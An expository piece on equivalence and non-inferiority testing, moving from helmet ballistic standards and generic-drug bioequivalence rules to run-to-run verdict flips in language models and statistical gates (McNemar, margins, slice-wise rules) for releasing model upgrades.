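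Hester and Freeman deal with this by adding limits for each part of the test. Their example allows at most three penetrations overall and at most two for any one size, condition or shot location. They chose these added limits so that a helmet with the same penetration rate everywhere would rarely exceed them. By a rough calculation, they reduce the chance of passing at a 0.5% penetration rate from 97% to about 95%.

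The committee also suggested counting failed helmets instead of penetrations. Five penetrations in one helmet may result from a single bad shell, whereas one penetration in the same spot on each of five helmets suggests a weakness in the design. A plan that allows one failed helmet in 16, with five shots at each, has almost the same curve as a plan that allows one penetration in 77 shots.

The committee wanted testers to calculate an upper bound on the penetration rate after every test, whatever the tolerance. One penetration in 240 shots gives a 90% upper bound of 1.6%, and 17 give a bound of almost 10%. Both designs pass, but a buyer would want to know about the difference.

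The Army's specification of September 2015, *AR PD 14 01* (2015), still allowed no penetrations in the first 22 shots and then applied the 90/90 standard to all shots together. By June 2019, *AR/PD 14-01 Rev C Amendment 1* (2019) had replaced the 90/90 standard with a limit of three penetrations in the whole test and two for any one size, condition or location. It kept the 22-shot stage, so a design with a 0.5% penetration rate still had about one chance in ten of failing at that stage.

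## Generic drugs: a reference product that can fail against itself

Drug regulators have long judged generic drugs against existing products, as the National Research Council committee wanted the military to judge new helmets against the ones in use. A company that copies a drug has to show that its copy releases the active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount as a reference product, usually the original brand. Regulators call two such products bioequivalent. The company doesn't have to repeat the trials that showed the original works.

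A standard study uses a crossover design, in which a few dozen healthy volunteers take one dose of each product in random order, with a long enough gap for the first dose to leave the body. Because everyone takes both products, stable differences between people cancel out. The researchers use blood samples to calculate the drug's peak concentration and the total exposure over time.

*Implementation of a Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence Approach for Highly Variable Generic Drug* (Davit, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes the rule that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to the results. For each measure, the researchers divide the copy's average by the reference's. The 90% confidence interval for this ratio must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. Statisticians call this average bioequivalence. They work with logarithms, which make the limits symmetrical (ln 0.80 is −0.223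 and ln 1.25 is 0.223).

### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, splits the question in two. One test asks whether the data rule out a true ratio of 80% or less, and the other asks whether they rule out 125% or more. The copy passes only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. Write D for the observed difference between the log averages, SE for its standard error, and t for the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution (1.72 in a crossover study with 24 people). The two conditions are

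(D + 0.223)/SE ≥ t and (0.223 − D)/SE ≥ t.

Together, the two one-sided tests require the 90% interval, from D − t·SE to D + t·SE, to fit between −0.223 and 0.223. This interval leaves out 5% on each side. A copy whose true ratio is exactly 125% passes at most 5% of the time, so the rule limits false acceptance to 5%.

This is an equivalence test, which rules out a large difference in either direction. A non-inferiority test rules out only a large loss. Drugs need an equivalence test because too high a dose can also do harm. A developer comparing failure rates needs only a non-inferiority test, since a lower rate is never a problem.

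The conditions also determine the tolerance, which is the largest observed difference that can pass. On the log scale, the margin is 0.223 and the tolerance is 0.223 − t·SE, so a noisier study has a smaller tolerance. If t·SE is 0.10, the observed ratio must be between 88% and 113%.

Before Schuirmann's paper, many analysts used a method that could fail a study for being more precise. They tested for a difference between the products and declared them equivalent if they found no significant difference, provided that the study had at least an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. In one of Schuirmann's examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The old method declares the products equivalent when the standard error is 6 but not when it is 2, although the more precise study is much better evidence that the difference is below 20. Under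 the two one-sided tests, only the more precise study passes. The old method's false acceptance rate could also exceed 5%, reaching 9.6% in a study with about 42 people. A developer who promotes a model because a small test found "no significant difference" makes a similar mistake, usually without checking the test's power.

### When the reference fails

Some drugs reach different levels in the same person from one dose to the next. Regulators call a drug highly variable if this within-person variation is 30% or more of the average. *Generics in transplantation medicine* reports a study of the transplant drug mycophenolate mofetil in which the variation in peak concentration was 48.6%.

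Suppose 24 people take part in a crossover study of a drug with a variation of 50%. On the log scale, the within-person standard deviation is √ln(1 + 0.5²), or 0.472. The standard error is 0.472 × √(2/24), or 0.136. Multiplying by t gives a confidence interval half-width of 0.234, which is more than the margin of 0.223. Even if the observed ratio is exactly 1, the interval runs from 79% to 126%, and the study fails.

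The study has to estimate the variation, though, and the estimate will sometimes be too low. If it is below about 47% and the observed ratio is very close to 1, the reference can pass against itself. Overall, it passes only about 6% of the time.

Davit and colleagues point to studies of brand-name chlorpromazine and verapamil as evidence that real reference products run into this problem. More volunteers solve it, at a price. The table gives the number of people that a crossover study needs for an 80% chance of passing, from the same paper:

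| Within-person variation | True ratio 100% | True ratio 105% | True ratio 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 30% | 32 | 38 | 68 |
| 45% | 66 | 80 | 142 |
| 60% | 108 | 132 | 236 |

Since July 2009, makers have had to send FDA their failed studies too. By 2012 the agency had reviewed 205 of them, and 45% were of highly variable drugs, which make up only about 20% of the products submitted. These failures came from 45 applications. In 41, the maker later passed by testing more people, and in three by switching to the scaled method described below. Only one maker changed the drug. This suggests most of the failures were false rejections, although the survey leaves out makers that gave up and never applied.

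Repeated attempts also give bad copies more chances to pass, as they do for bad models at the twelve-probe gate. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) still requires makers to submit every study of the same formulation and asks them to explain any that failed.

A standard study uses one batch of each product, so adding volunteers doesn't help when the product varies between manufacturing batches. Burmeister Getz, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Multiple-Batch Approaches to Pharmacokinetic Bioequivalence Testing for Orally Inhaled Drug*, report that batches of the asthma inhaler Advair Diskus repeatedly failed the standard test against each other.

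Under their formulas, if a study has 64 people, a within-person variation of 20% and a between-batch variation of 10%, two batches of the same product pass about 74% of the time. A copy with a true ratio of 125% passes about 34% of the time instead of 5%. With an unlimited number of people, the reference would still fail against itself about 11% of the time, and the copy would pass half the time. If the same 64 people instead receive eight batches of each product, and the analysis treats batches as a source of random variation, the reference passes about 90% of the time and the copy at most about 5%.

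### Limits that follow the reference's variation

For highly variable drugs, regulators let the margin grow with the variation of the reference. Each volunteer takes the reference at least twice, so the study can measure how much its level changes from dose to dose in the same person. Write s for the standard deviation of those changes on the log scale, and T and R for the true log averages of the copy and the reference. FDA's criterion is

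(T − R)²/s² ≤ (0.223/0.25)²,

which amounts to limits of ±0.893s on the log scale. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft that FDA (2026) has since made final, sets out the procedure:

- If the measured s is below 0.294, which corresponds to a variation of about 30%, the ordinary 80–125% rule applies.
- Otherwise, the 95% upper confidence bound for (T − R)² − 0.797s² must be zero or less.
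- In the second case, the observed ratio must also lie between 80% and 125%.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Investigation of Bioequivalence* (2010) allows wider limits only for peak concentration. It sets them at ±0.760s once the variation exceeds 30%, and stops widening them at 50%. It also limits the observed ratio. Here are the limits under each rule:

| Reference's variation | European limits | FDA's implied limits |
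|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80–125% | 80–125% |
| 40% | 75–134% | 71–141% |
| 50% | 70–143% | 66–152% |
| 60% | 70–143% | 61–164% |

Giving each product twice roughly halves the number of people needed, but each person takes twice as many doses, so the total number of doses stays about the same. At a variation of 45%, 34 people taking four doses replace 66 people taking two. The wider limits do reduce the total amount of testing. In simulations with a variation of 60%, *Evaluation of a scaling approach for the bioequivalence of highly variable drugs* (2008) found that studies passed more than 90% of the time with scaled limits and about 22% of the time without them.

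Between 2007 and 2012, the FDA reviewed 64 studies that used scaling, and 62 met its criteria. One of the other two failed because its observed ratios were above 125%. The maker repeated the study with the same formulation and no more participants than before, and passed.

### Does scaling reward a noisy reference?

A copy faces a looser standard when the original's level varies widely. Davit and colleagues defend this by arguing that patients took the original safely and with benefit in its clinical trials despite that variation, so a modest shift in the average should matter less. A copy can't widen its own limits by varying more, because the limits depend only on the original's variation. Extra variation in the copy widens the confidence interval and makes a pass less likely.

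The limit on the observed ratio is a further restraint. One approved generic in the FDA paper had an observed peak of 119% of the original's, with an interval from 100% to 133%, which would have failed the ordinary rule. The reference varied so much that the scaled limits ran from about 58% to 173%, so the limit on the observed ratio was much tighter. In simulations, this limit usually decides the result once the variation exceeds 50% to 60%.

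This tolerance on the observed ratio doesn't guarantee that the true ratio is within 125%. Suppose a copy delivers 40% more drug than the reference, the reference has a variation of 60%, and 24 people take each product twice. The observed ratio will still fall below 125% about 16% of the time. The FDA adopted this limit partly to give doctors and patients confidence, after most members of its advisory committee had voted against it or abstained.

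The 30% cut-off causes a different problem when the true variation is close to 30%, because whether a study gets the wider limits then depends on chance. *Critical Remarks on Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence* (Schütz, Labes and Wolfsegger, 2022) simulated a million studies for each of many settings. Under the European rule, the false acceptance rate reached about 8%. If wider limits are justified only above a variation of 30%, the rate under the FDA's rule reached 13% to 17%, depending on the number of people.

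FDA considers wider limits justified from a true s of 0.25, a variation of about 25%, but as a precaution applies them only from a measured s of 0.294. When false acceptances are defined by the true value of 0.25, their highest rate was 6% to 7%. Schütz and colleagues reject that definition because FDA doesn't use it to approve products. The two sides disagree about which true differences are acceptable, and simulations can't settle that. On either definition, FDA's excess false acceptances occur near the cut-off, and above it the false acceptance rate is below 5%.

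The margin also varies between studies because it is estimated from each study's data. In 500 simulated studies of a drug with a true variation of 40%, FDA's lower limit should have been 71%, but it ranged from 60% to 80%. Two copies of the same drug could therefore be held to different limits. Schütz and colleagues would prefer a fixed, wider range for highly variable drugs, and a stricter significance level until regulators adopt such a range. South Africa already uses a fixed range of 75–133%.

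Scaling can also make equivalence depend on which product is the reference. If the original varies much more than the copy and their averages differ slightly, the copy may pass against the original while the original would fail against the copy.

Regulators still disagree about these rules. According to *The bioequivalence study design recommendations for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms*, the United States scales its limits without a fixed cap, while most other regulators in the survey set one. An international guideline is in preparation, and the FDA expects a draft for consultation in June 2027.

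### Drugs with little room for error

For some drugs, a small change in blood level can cause harm or stop the treatment from working. Regulators call these narrow therapeutic index drugs and hold generic copies to tighter limits, usually 90–111% in Europe.

FDA scales the limits here too, but with stricter constants, so a reference with little variation gets a narrow range. The copy must also pass the ordinary 80–125% rule, so a highly variable reference can't widen the limits beyond that. The maker must also show that the copy's within-person variation is less than 2.5 times the reference's. Without this check, a copy could match the reference on average while giving patients much less predictable doses.

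*Evaluation of a Proposed Approach for the Determination of the Bioequivalence Acceptance* examines a similar scaling rule for Europe. The rule would need fewer volunteers when the reference varies moderately, but it raises false acceptances near its cut-off, at a variation of 13.9%. Limiting the observed ratio to 90–111% reduces the risk of accepting copies that differ by more than 10%.

### Where a margin comes from

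Schuirmann leaves the choice of margin to experts in medicine and drug formulation, since statistics can't determine how large a difference matters to patients. The FDA describes the 80–125% range as a clinical judgement. Schütz and colleagues call the 20% on which the range is based arbitrary, but note that decades of switching between originals and generics have revealed no evident problems, apart from case reports on narrow therapeutic index drugs. The 10% limit for helmets had no comparable record to support it.

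In trials that compare patients' outcomes, researchers usually derive a non-inferiority margin from the reference drug's benefit over a placebo. Suppose earlier trials found that an antibiotic cures 80% of patients and a placebo 60%. The benefit is about 20 percentage points, but the lower end of its confidence interval might be 16. If doctors insist that a new drug keep at least half of those 16 points, the margin is 8 points. This reasoning fails if the antibiotic no longer works as well as it did then, for example because bacteria have become resistant.

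A poorly run trial can also make two drugs seem equally effective. If many patients don't use their medication, even a useless drug may seem as good as the reference. For generics that act locally, such as skin creams, the FDA therefore recommends a third group that receives a placebo. Both products must beat the placebo, which shows that the trial could have detected a difference.

### Drift through successive references

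Even a well-chosen margin limits the loss in only one comparison. If the antibiotic's successor cures 72% of patients and becomes the next reference, a third drug could cure 64% and a fourth 56%. Each drug would be within the 8-point margin of its reference, but the fourth would be worse than the placebo.

The test accepts a drug that is a full margin worse at most 5% of the time. But a trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time also passes one that is half a margin worse about 43% of the time. Five such replacements in a row would use up the antibiotic's entire benefit. This drift becomes likely when most candidates are slightly worse than the drugs they replace, as they may be when makers compete on cost. It isn't inevitable, because better candidates pass more often than worse ones.

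Generics largely avoid this because each one is compared with the same reference. For each drug, the FDA designates a reference standard, usually the original, which generic makers must use in their human studies. The hundredth generic therefore has to be as close to the original as the first had to be. OmniPilot's update rule, by contrast, compares each new version with the last one adopted.

Two generics tested against the same original can differ more from each other than either does from the original. If one delivers 10% less of the drug than the original and the other delivers 10% more, a patient who switches from the stronger to the weaker gets 18% less. If the original's maker stops selling it, FDA may designate another product as the reference standard, and later generics can then move further from the original.

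## Re-running an unchanged language model

A language model's answers to the same question can vary from one run to the next. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon measured how often this changes a test verdict. They wanted to know whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse, so they first had to find out how much the results change when the model stays the same.

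They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 25,282 items from six public benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always wrote the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) instead of picking one partly at random. In theory, the same input should then always give the same output. But a second run of the same command produced 331 flips (1.3% of items), where a flip is an item on which two runs, or two systems, get different verdicts. Of these, 163 went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, so the score rose only from 42.43% to 42.45%.

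Hardware and software changes that should make no difference caused more flips. Running the model on one GPU instead of eight flipped 2.4% of verdicts, using an older type of GPU flipped 2.7%, and using different serving software flipped 2.8%. Scores on single benchmarks changed more than the total score did. On the older GPUs, the model gained 0.53 points on a set of 756 reasoning problems. With the different serving software, it lost 0.92 points on 541 tests of following instructions. A gate that allowed a loss of at most half a point on each benchmark would have rejected the unchanged model for that loss.

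### Rounding and near-ties

Language models usually calculate with 16-bit numbers, which hold only a few significant digits. Because the computer rounds after each step, the order of additions can change the result. In the common bfloat16 format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs reduce these errors, but don't eliminate them, by keeping running totals in a more precise format. The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

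Errors this small matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, because rounding can then decide which one the model writes, and all the text after it may be different. That would explain why 328 of the 331 flips were among the 5,000 mathematics problems, where the model writes out a whole solution. The other three were in the instruction-following tests, which also need a written answer. The remaining four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and none of their 19,741 verdicts flipped.

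Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested how processing other requests at the same time affects a model's results. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 verdicts changed between the two runs. When they sent the requests one at a time, four changed.

In another pair of runs, nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. A developer might conclude that the model had lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained the ability to solve six, although nobody had trained it between the runs. When Xu and colleagues ran each problem 128 times and compared the success rates, only one problem changed from solved to unsolved, and none changed from unsolved to solved.

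Developers who run their own servers can remove most of this variation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical when the company used software whose results don't depend on how the server groups its requests. This software reduces the number of requests a server can handle by about a third.

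However, it only makes the same model repeatable. A candidate whose numbers differ even slightly from the reference's can still resolve near-ties differently. If a developer runs the reference twice on such servers and sees no flips, that doesn't justify a tolerance of zero.

### Newer models and agents

Systems from 2026 also flip. The table compares two runs of each. The Claude figures come from *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026), a small company's report on its own product. The Gemini figures come from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), and the last two rows come from *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents at temperature zero.

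| System | Test | Items | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | questions about long chat histories | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | customer-management tasks | 555 | 30 | 5.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | web-development tasks | 980 | 113 | 11.5% |
| GLM-5 | web-development tasks | 820 | 104 | 12.7% |

Gemini passed 480 tasks in each run, but 15 tasks changed from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. Over three runs, it passed 86% of tasks on average but passed only 78% of them in all three. Some of this variation may come from the other language model, which plays the customer.

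Agents' results also depend on timing. In the web-development tests, an agent sometimes queried a server that was still starting, got an error, and took a different path. A slow network connection could push a step past its time limit in one run but not in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents 60,000 times on a benchmark of software bugs and found that the score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced this variation.

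Some differences don't average out over repeated runs, because they come from the test set-up. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model scored six points higher on a set of command-line tasks with unlimited computing resources than with strictly enforced limits. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their programming interfaces (APIs) and their chat websites. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the APIs. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. A developer who tests the reference one way and the candidate another could mistake such a gap for a change in the model.

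Customers who use a model over the internet can't be sure it hasn't changed between runs. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, then only 12 in a later one. The data can't show whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its results vary more than the first three runs suggested. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed between 27 and 29 throughout.

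### A rule that no item may get worse

Suppose a gate rejects any candidate that fails an item the reference passed. At Llama's flip rate of 1.3%, with half the flips going from right to wrong, each item has a 0.65% chance of flipping that way. If the developer draws 1,000 items at random from the six benchmarks, the chance that none does is 0.99345^1000, so the unchanged model would pass about once in 700 tries.

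Whether the rerun passes depends on the choice of items. It would have passed on 1,000 of the multiple-choice items, since none of them flipped. On 1,000 of the mathematics problems, about 32 results would get worse on average, and the model would almost never pass.

A shorter test makes the rule easier to pass, including for worse candidates. Chanhnourack required that no answer change from right to wrong on a control set of 60 questions. The rule rejected an added checking step that repaired three wrong answers but broke 11 of 58 correct ones. But it passed a version of the system whose language model reasoned for longer and ran through different software. On all 500 questions, that version scored 461 and 465 in two runs, while the same model with less reasoning scored 476 and 474. By the bound for a clean run, zero losses in 60 questions are compatible with a loss rate of up to 4.9%, so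 the control set was too small to rule out a drop of this size.

### The McNemar test

A better rule compares losses with gains. The statistician Quinn McNemar published the basic test in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, which looks only for losses, with exact probabilities. In one of their comparisons, the candidate is the same Llama model with its attention calculations, and the stored data they draw on, in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. This saves memory. The developer runs both systems on the same items and sorts the results into four groups:

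| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| Reference wrong | 1,042 | 13,512 |

The reference scores (9,487 + 1,241)/25,282, or 42.43%, and the candidate scores (9,487 + 1,042)/25,282, or 41.65%. The 9,487 items that both got right cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, and the 13,512 that both got wrong add nothing to either. The difference of (1,241 − 1,042)/25,282, or 0.79 points, therefore comes entirely from the 2,283 flips, which are the only evidence of which system is better.

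If the systems are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The number of losses is then distributed like the number of heads in 2,283 fair coin tosses, with a mean of 1,141.5 and a standard deviation of √2,283/2, or about 24. The observed 1,241 losses are more than four standard deviations above the mean. The exact chance of at least that many is about one in 59,000, so the test flags the candidate as worse.

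At the usual 5% level, the test flags an equally good candidate at most 5% of the time, however many items flip between the two systems. The rerun of Qwen3-8B had nine losses and six gains. Chance alone would produce at least nine losses in 15 flips 30% of the time, so the test doesn't flag the model. The test needs at least five flips before it can flag anything, because even four losses out of four would happen 6% of the time by chance.

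Comparing item by item makes the test much more sensitive. If two equally accurate systems flip on a share d of n items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(d/n), which is 0.19 points here. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of items would give a standard error of 0.44 points, and the loss of 0.79 points would then be only 1.8 standard errors instead of 4.2.

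The coin-toss calculation assumes flips are independent. In one web-development project in *WatchPoint*, an unchanged agent passed seven tasks in one run and failed all seven in the next, with no gains. Under the calculation, the chance of this is one in 128, so the test would flag the agent. But each project stopped at the first task the agent couldn't complete, so a single early failure probably caused all seven losses. A developer should count such a project as one item.

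Repeated runs of the same item aren't independent either. If ten runs all gave the same verdicts, counting each as a new item would multiply the losses and gains by ten and make a chance difference look certain. Kübler and colleagues average the runs for each item. They then randomly swap the two systems' averages on each item, many times over, and count how often the result is a loss as large as the observed one. They used this method on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with 24 runs per question. A rerun scored 0.47 points higher, and they correctly found no loss.

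### What the test flagged and cleared

Kübler and colleagues compared their test with two rules of thumb taken from earlier work. One rejects a candidate that loses more than two points, and the other rejects a candidate if at least 5% of verdicts flip. The candidates here are Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, most of them compressed by storing some of their numbers in fewer bits:

| Candidate | Loss in points | Flips | 2-point rule | 5%-flip rule | McNemar test |
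|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain rerun | −0.02 | 1.3% | passes | passes | passes |
| 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 8.7% | passes | rejects | passes |
| 8B, 8-bit attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | passes | rejects | rejects |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | passes | rejects | rejects |
| 70B, 8-bit attention | 0.29 | 4.2% | passes | passes | rejects |
| 70B, 8-bit integers | 0.61 | 4.2% | passes | passes | rejects |

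The two-point rule passes all six candidates. The 5%-flip rule doesn't distinguish the second candidate from the third because their flip rates are almost the same. One had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains, and the other had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. The 5%-flip rule also passes both 70B models, which flip less often but have more losses than gains.

A total over several benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore add two tests to the overall one, one on the benchmark with the clearest loss and one that combines the evidence from each benchmark. They flag a candidate if any of the three tests is significant at the 5% level. An 8B model with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, but on a set of difficult science questions it had 17 losses and four gains. The overall test was not significant, but the other two were. Using three tests raises the false alarm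 rate, to as much as 15% in theory, though it was lower in most of their simulations.

The test doesn't show whether a loss matters. With more than 20,000 items, it flagged the 70B model for losing 0.29 points, which a developer might accept in exchange for a cheaper model. A developer who uses the test as a gate in effect sets a margin of zero.

### Removing items that never flip

Since only flips count, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the 8B model ten times on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, this time making it write out its answers at a temperature slightly above zero. On 5,604 questions, the verdict was the same in all ten runs. The remaining 6,428 questions still contained 89% of the flips caused by 8-bit attention and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights.

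The shorter test has almost the same power to detect a loss, but the same lost answers make up a larger share of its total, so a loss of one point on the full set becomes nearly two points on the shorter one. A developer who shortens a test this way must also rescale the margin.

For a gate against dangerous behaviour, removing probes that the reference always passes is risky, because a new, consistent fault is easiest to see on them. The developer can more safely drop probes that the reference always fails, since the candidate can't do worse on them, but would then miss any improvement there.

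### Why "no significant loss" is not enough

Suppose a candidate's result differs from the baseline's on 10 of 100 items, with seven losses and three gains. A candidate as good as the baseline would do at least this badly 17% of the time, so the McNemar test finds no significant loss. But the observed loss is four points, the upper 95% bound on the true loss is about nine, and the test was too small to detect a loss reliably. Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no loss is a mistake already familiar from comparisons of generic drugs.

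A gate that promotes every candidate the test doesn't flag will therefore let through many worse ones. With 500 items and a flip rate of 10%, it promotes a candidate that is truly two points worse about 59% of the time, but with 25,282 items it almost never does. A pass on the larger test also puts a tighter limit on the possible loss. For the 8B model in 8-bit floating point, which passed, the upper bound is about 0.3 points.

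Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined how often published results can support a claim that two models are equivalent. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test, from public records that include the verdict on every item. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model lost 34 of 198 items and gained 34 others.

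A high ratio of flips to net change isn't a sign of damage, since rerunning the unchanged Llama model gave a ratio of 331 to 5. Flips make the difference between two scores uncertain, and most of the tests were too small for the number of flips they produced. Among older compressed models, 5% of comparisons showed equivalence within two points, 27% showed a significant difference, and about 70% showed neither. For newer ones, the figures were 17%, 6%, and about 78%.

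Singh then checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None had a margin declared in advance, and none was published with item-by-item results for the tests behind it. Ten were expressed only in words such as "negligible". The claims may still be true. Of the 11 with enough detail to assess, ten were based on enough test items for a two-point margin by Singh's formula. The other used 1,838 items, slightly fewer than the 2,010 required.

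### How many items a margin needs

A non-inferiority test promotes a candidate only if the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin m. For a candidate exactly as good as the reference, the observed loss is below 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. So the candidate passes 80% of the time if 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors fit within the margin. With a standard error of √(d/n), this gives the number of items:

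n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)² × d,

where d is the flip rate and m is written as a fraction. Singh applies this to two compressed versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but they flipped on 17.66% of items. With a margin of two points, the formula gives (2.487/0.02)² × 0.1766, or about 2,730 items. The test had 1,000. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.24 points to a gain of 1.34, so a loss of more than two points was still possible.

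Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. The number also quadruples if the candidate is truly worse by half the margin and must still have the same 80% chance of passing, because only the other half of the margin is left to allow for random variation.

Singh says the formula gives an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing a two-sided equivalence test, but the chance is only 60%. The candidate can fail by seeming either too much worse or too much better, and each happens 20% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% means replacing 0.842 in the formula with 1.282, which requires 39% more items. A developer who only wants to rule out a loss can use the formula as it stands.

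The flip rate from a self-comparison gives a rough minimum for the number of tasks a test needs, since a changed model will usually flip more often than an unchanged one. Gemini 3.8 Flash flipped on 5.4% of its customer-management tasks. At that rate, a developer would need 836 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the model is no more than two percentage points worse than itself. The benchmark has 555, so the unchanged model would pass only about 65% of the time.

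Adding test items doesn't help when the variation comes from how the developer made or scored the candidate. The two compression methods in Singh's example each use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's numbers. Singh compared them on eight combinations of model and benchmark, with five text samples each. In five of the eight, the winner depended on the sample. As with the inhaler batches, testing several versions helps. Ranking the methods by their average over the five samples gave a fairly stable result in six of the eight combinations. Scoring can matter even more. In another of Singh's tests, changing the rule for finding the final answer in the model's text raised the score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same text.

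## Three release rules for a model upgrade

A developer who compares an upgrade with the reference gets an observed loss L and its standard error SE, and must use them to decide whether to release the upgrade. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian distinguish three rules that are easy to confuse. A true loss counts as harmful here if it is larger than the margin m.

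| Rule | Promote if |
|---|---|
| Observed loss within the margin | L ≤ m |
| No harm detected | L − 1.645 SE ≤ m |
| Harm ruled out | L + 1.645 SE ≤ m |

The factor 1.645 sets a 5% error rate. "Harm ruled out" is the non-inferiority test. "No harm detected" has the opposite sign in front of the standard error. A small test has a large standard error, so it makes "no harm detected" easier to pass and "harm ruled out" harder.

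In the paper's worked example, the margin is 5 points and the candidate is truly 20 points worse. The standard error is 10 points, about what 25 items would give if the two systems disagreed on a quarter of them. "No harm detected" promotes the candidate if its observed loss is at most 5 + 16.45 = 21.45 points, which happens 56% of the time. The non-inferiority test promotes it only after an observed gain of at least 11.45 points, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. The same calculation gives the chance of promotion for other candidates:

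| Rule | 20 points worse, SE 10 | Equally good, SE 10 | Equally good, SE 2 | Worse by exactly the margin, any SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss within the margin | 7% | 69% | 99% | 50% |
| No harm detected | 56% | 98% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| Harm ruled out | 0.08% | 13% | 80% | 5% |

With a standard error of 10 points, none of the three rules works well. The non-inferiority test rejects the harmful candidate, but it also rejects an equally good one 87% of the time. With a standard error of 2 points, all three promote the equally good candidate at least 80% of the time and almost never promote one that is 20 points worse. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the test is small.

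### The rules in use

OmniPilot's update rule depends only on the observed loss. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, used a rule of this kind with a margin of zero while training a small language model to predict what short programs print. Each newly trained version replaced the last if it gained more answers than it lost on 400 test programs. In two series of experiments, all 24 versions passed the gate, although nine of the gains weren't statistically significant. On a separate exam, 22 of the 24 were significantly better than their predecessors. One of the other two gained 18 answers on that exam and lost 28. The loose rule did little damage here because nearly every candidate was a real improvement, which a developer can't know in advance.

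*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses a form of "no harm detected". A new version passes if the test finds no significant loss and was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a loss of a chosen size. The second condition excludes tiny tests, but the rule can still penalise precision, as did the method drug analysts used before Schuirmann's paper.

Suppose the test must have a 90% chance of detecting a five-point loss. The old agent succeeds in 90% of 800 runs and the new one in 88% of 800. The loss isn't significant and the test is large enough, so the new agent passes. With 10,000 runs each and the same success rates, the loss is significant but still smaller than five points, so the verdict becomes "inconclusive", even though the larger test rules out a loss of more than about 2.7 points.

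### Many slices

To catch losses that an average would hide, a developer may set a margin for each slice, meaning a subset of the items such as one language or one subject, and require the candidate to pass on all of them. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 512 items per slice and a margin of 2 points. Their harmful candidate lost 2.2 points on one slice and gained 8 on every other. The table shows how often each rule promoted it in 20,000 trials:

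| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss within the margin | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No harm detected | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Harm ruled out | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The "no harm detected" rule gets worse at detecting real losses as slices are added, because it needs a correction for multiple tests. With 32 tests for harm, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a good candidate would often set off at least one. The usual correction divides the 5% by 32, so that a slice raises an alarm only if chance would produce such a result less than 0.16% of the time. This stricter threshold protects good candidates, but a real loss is also less likely to reach it. *AgentAssay* applies a similar correction across its test scenarios.

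The simulated loss was only slightly larger than the margin, so 99.7% is close to the worst case. In the same set-up, a candidate that lost 4 points on the one slice would pass about 77% of the time, and one that lost 6 points would pass about 5% of the time.

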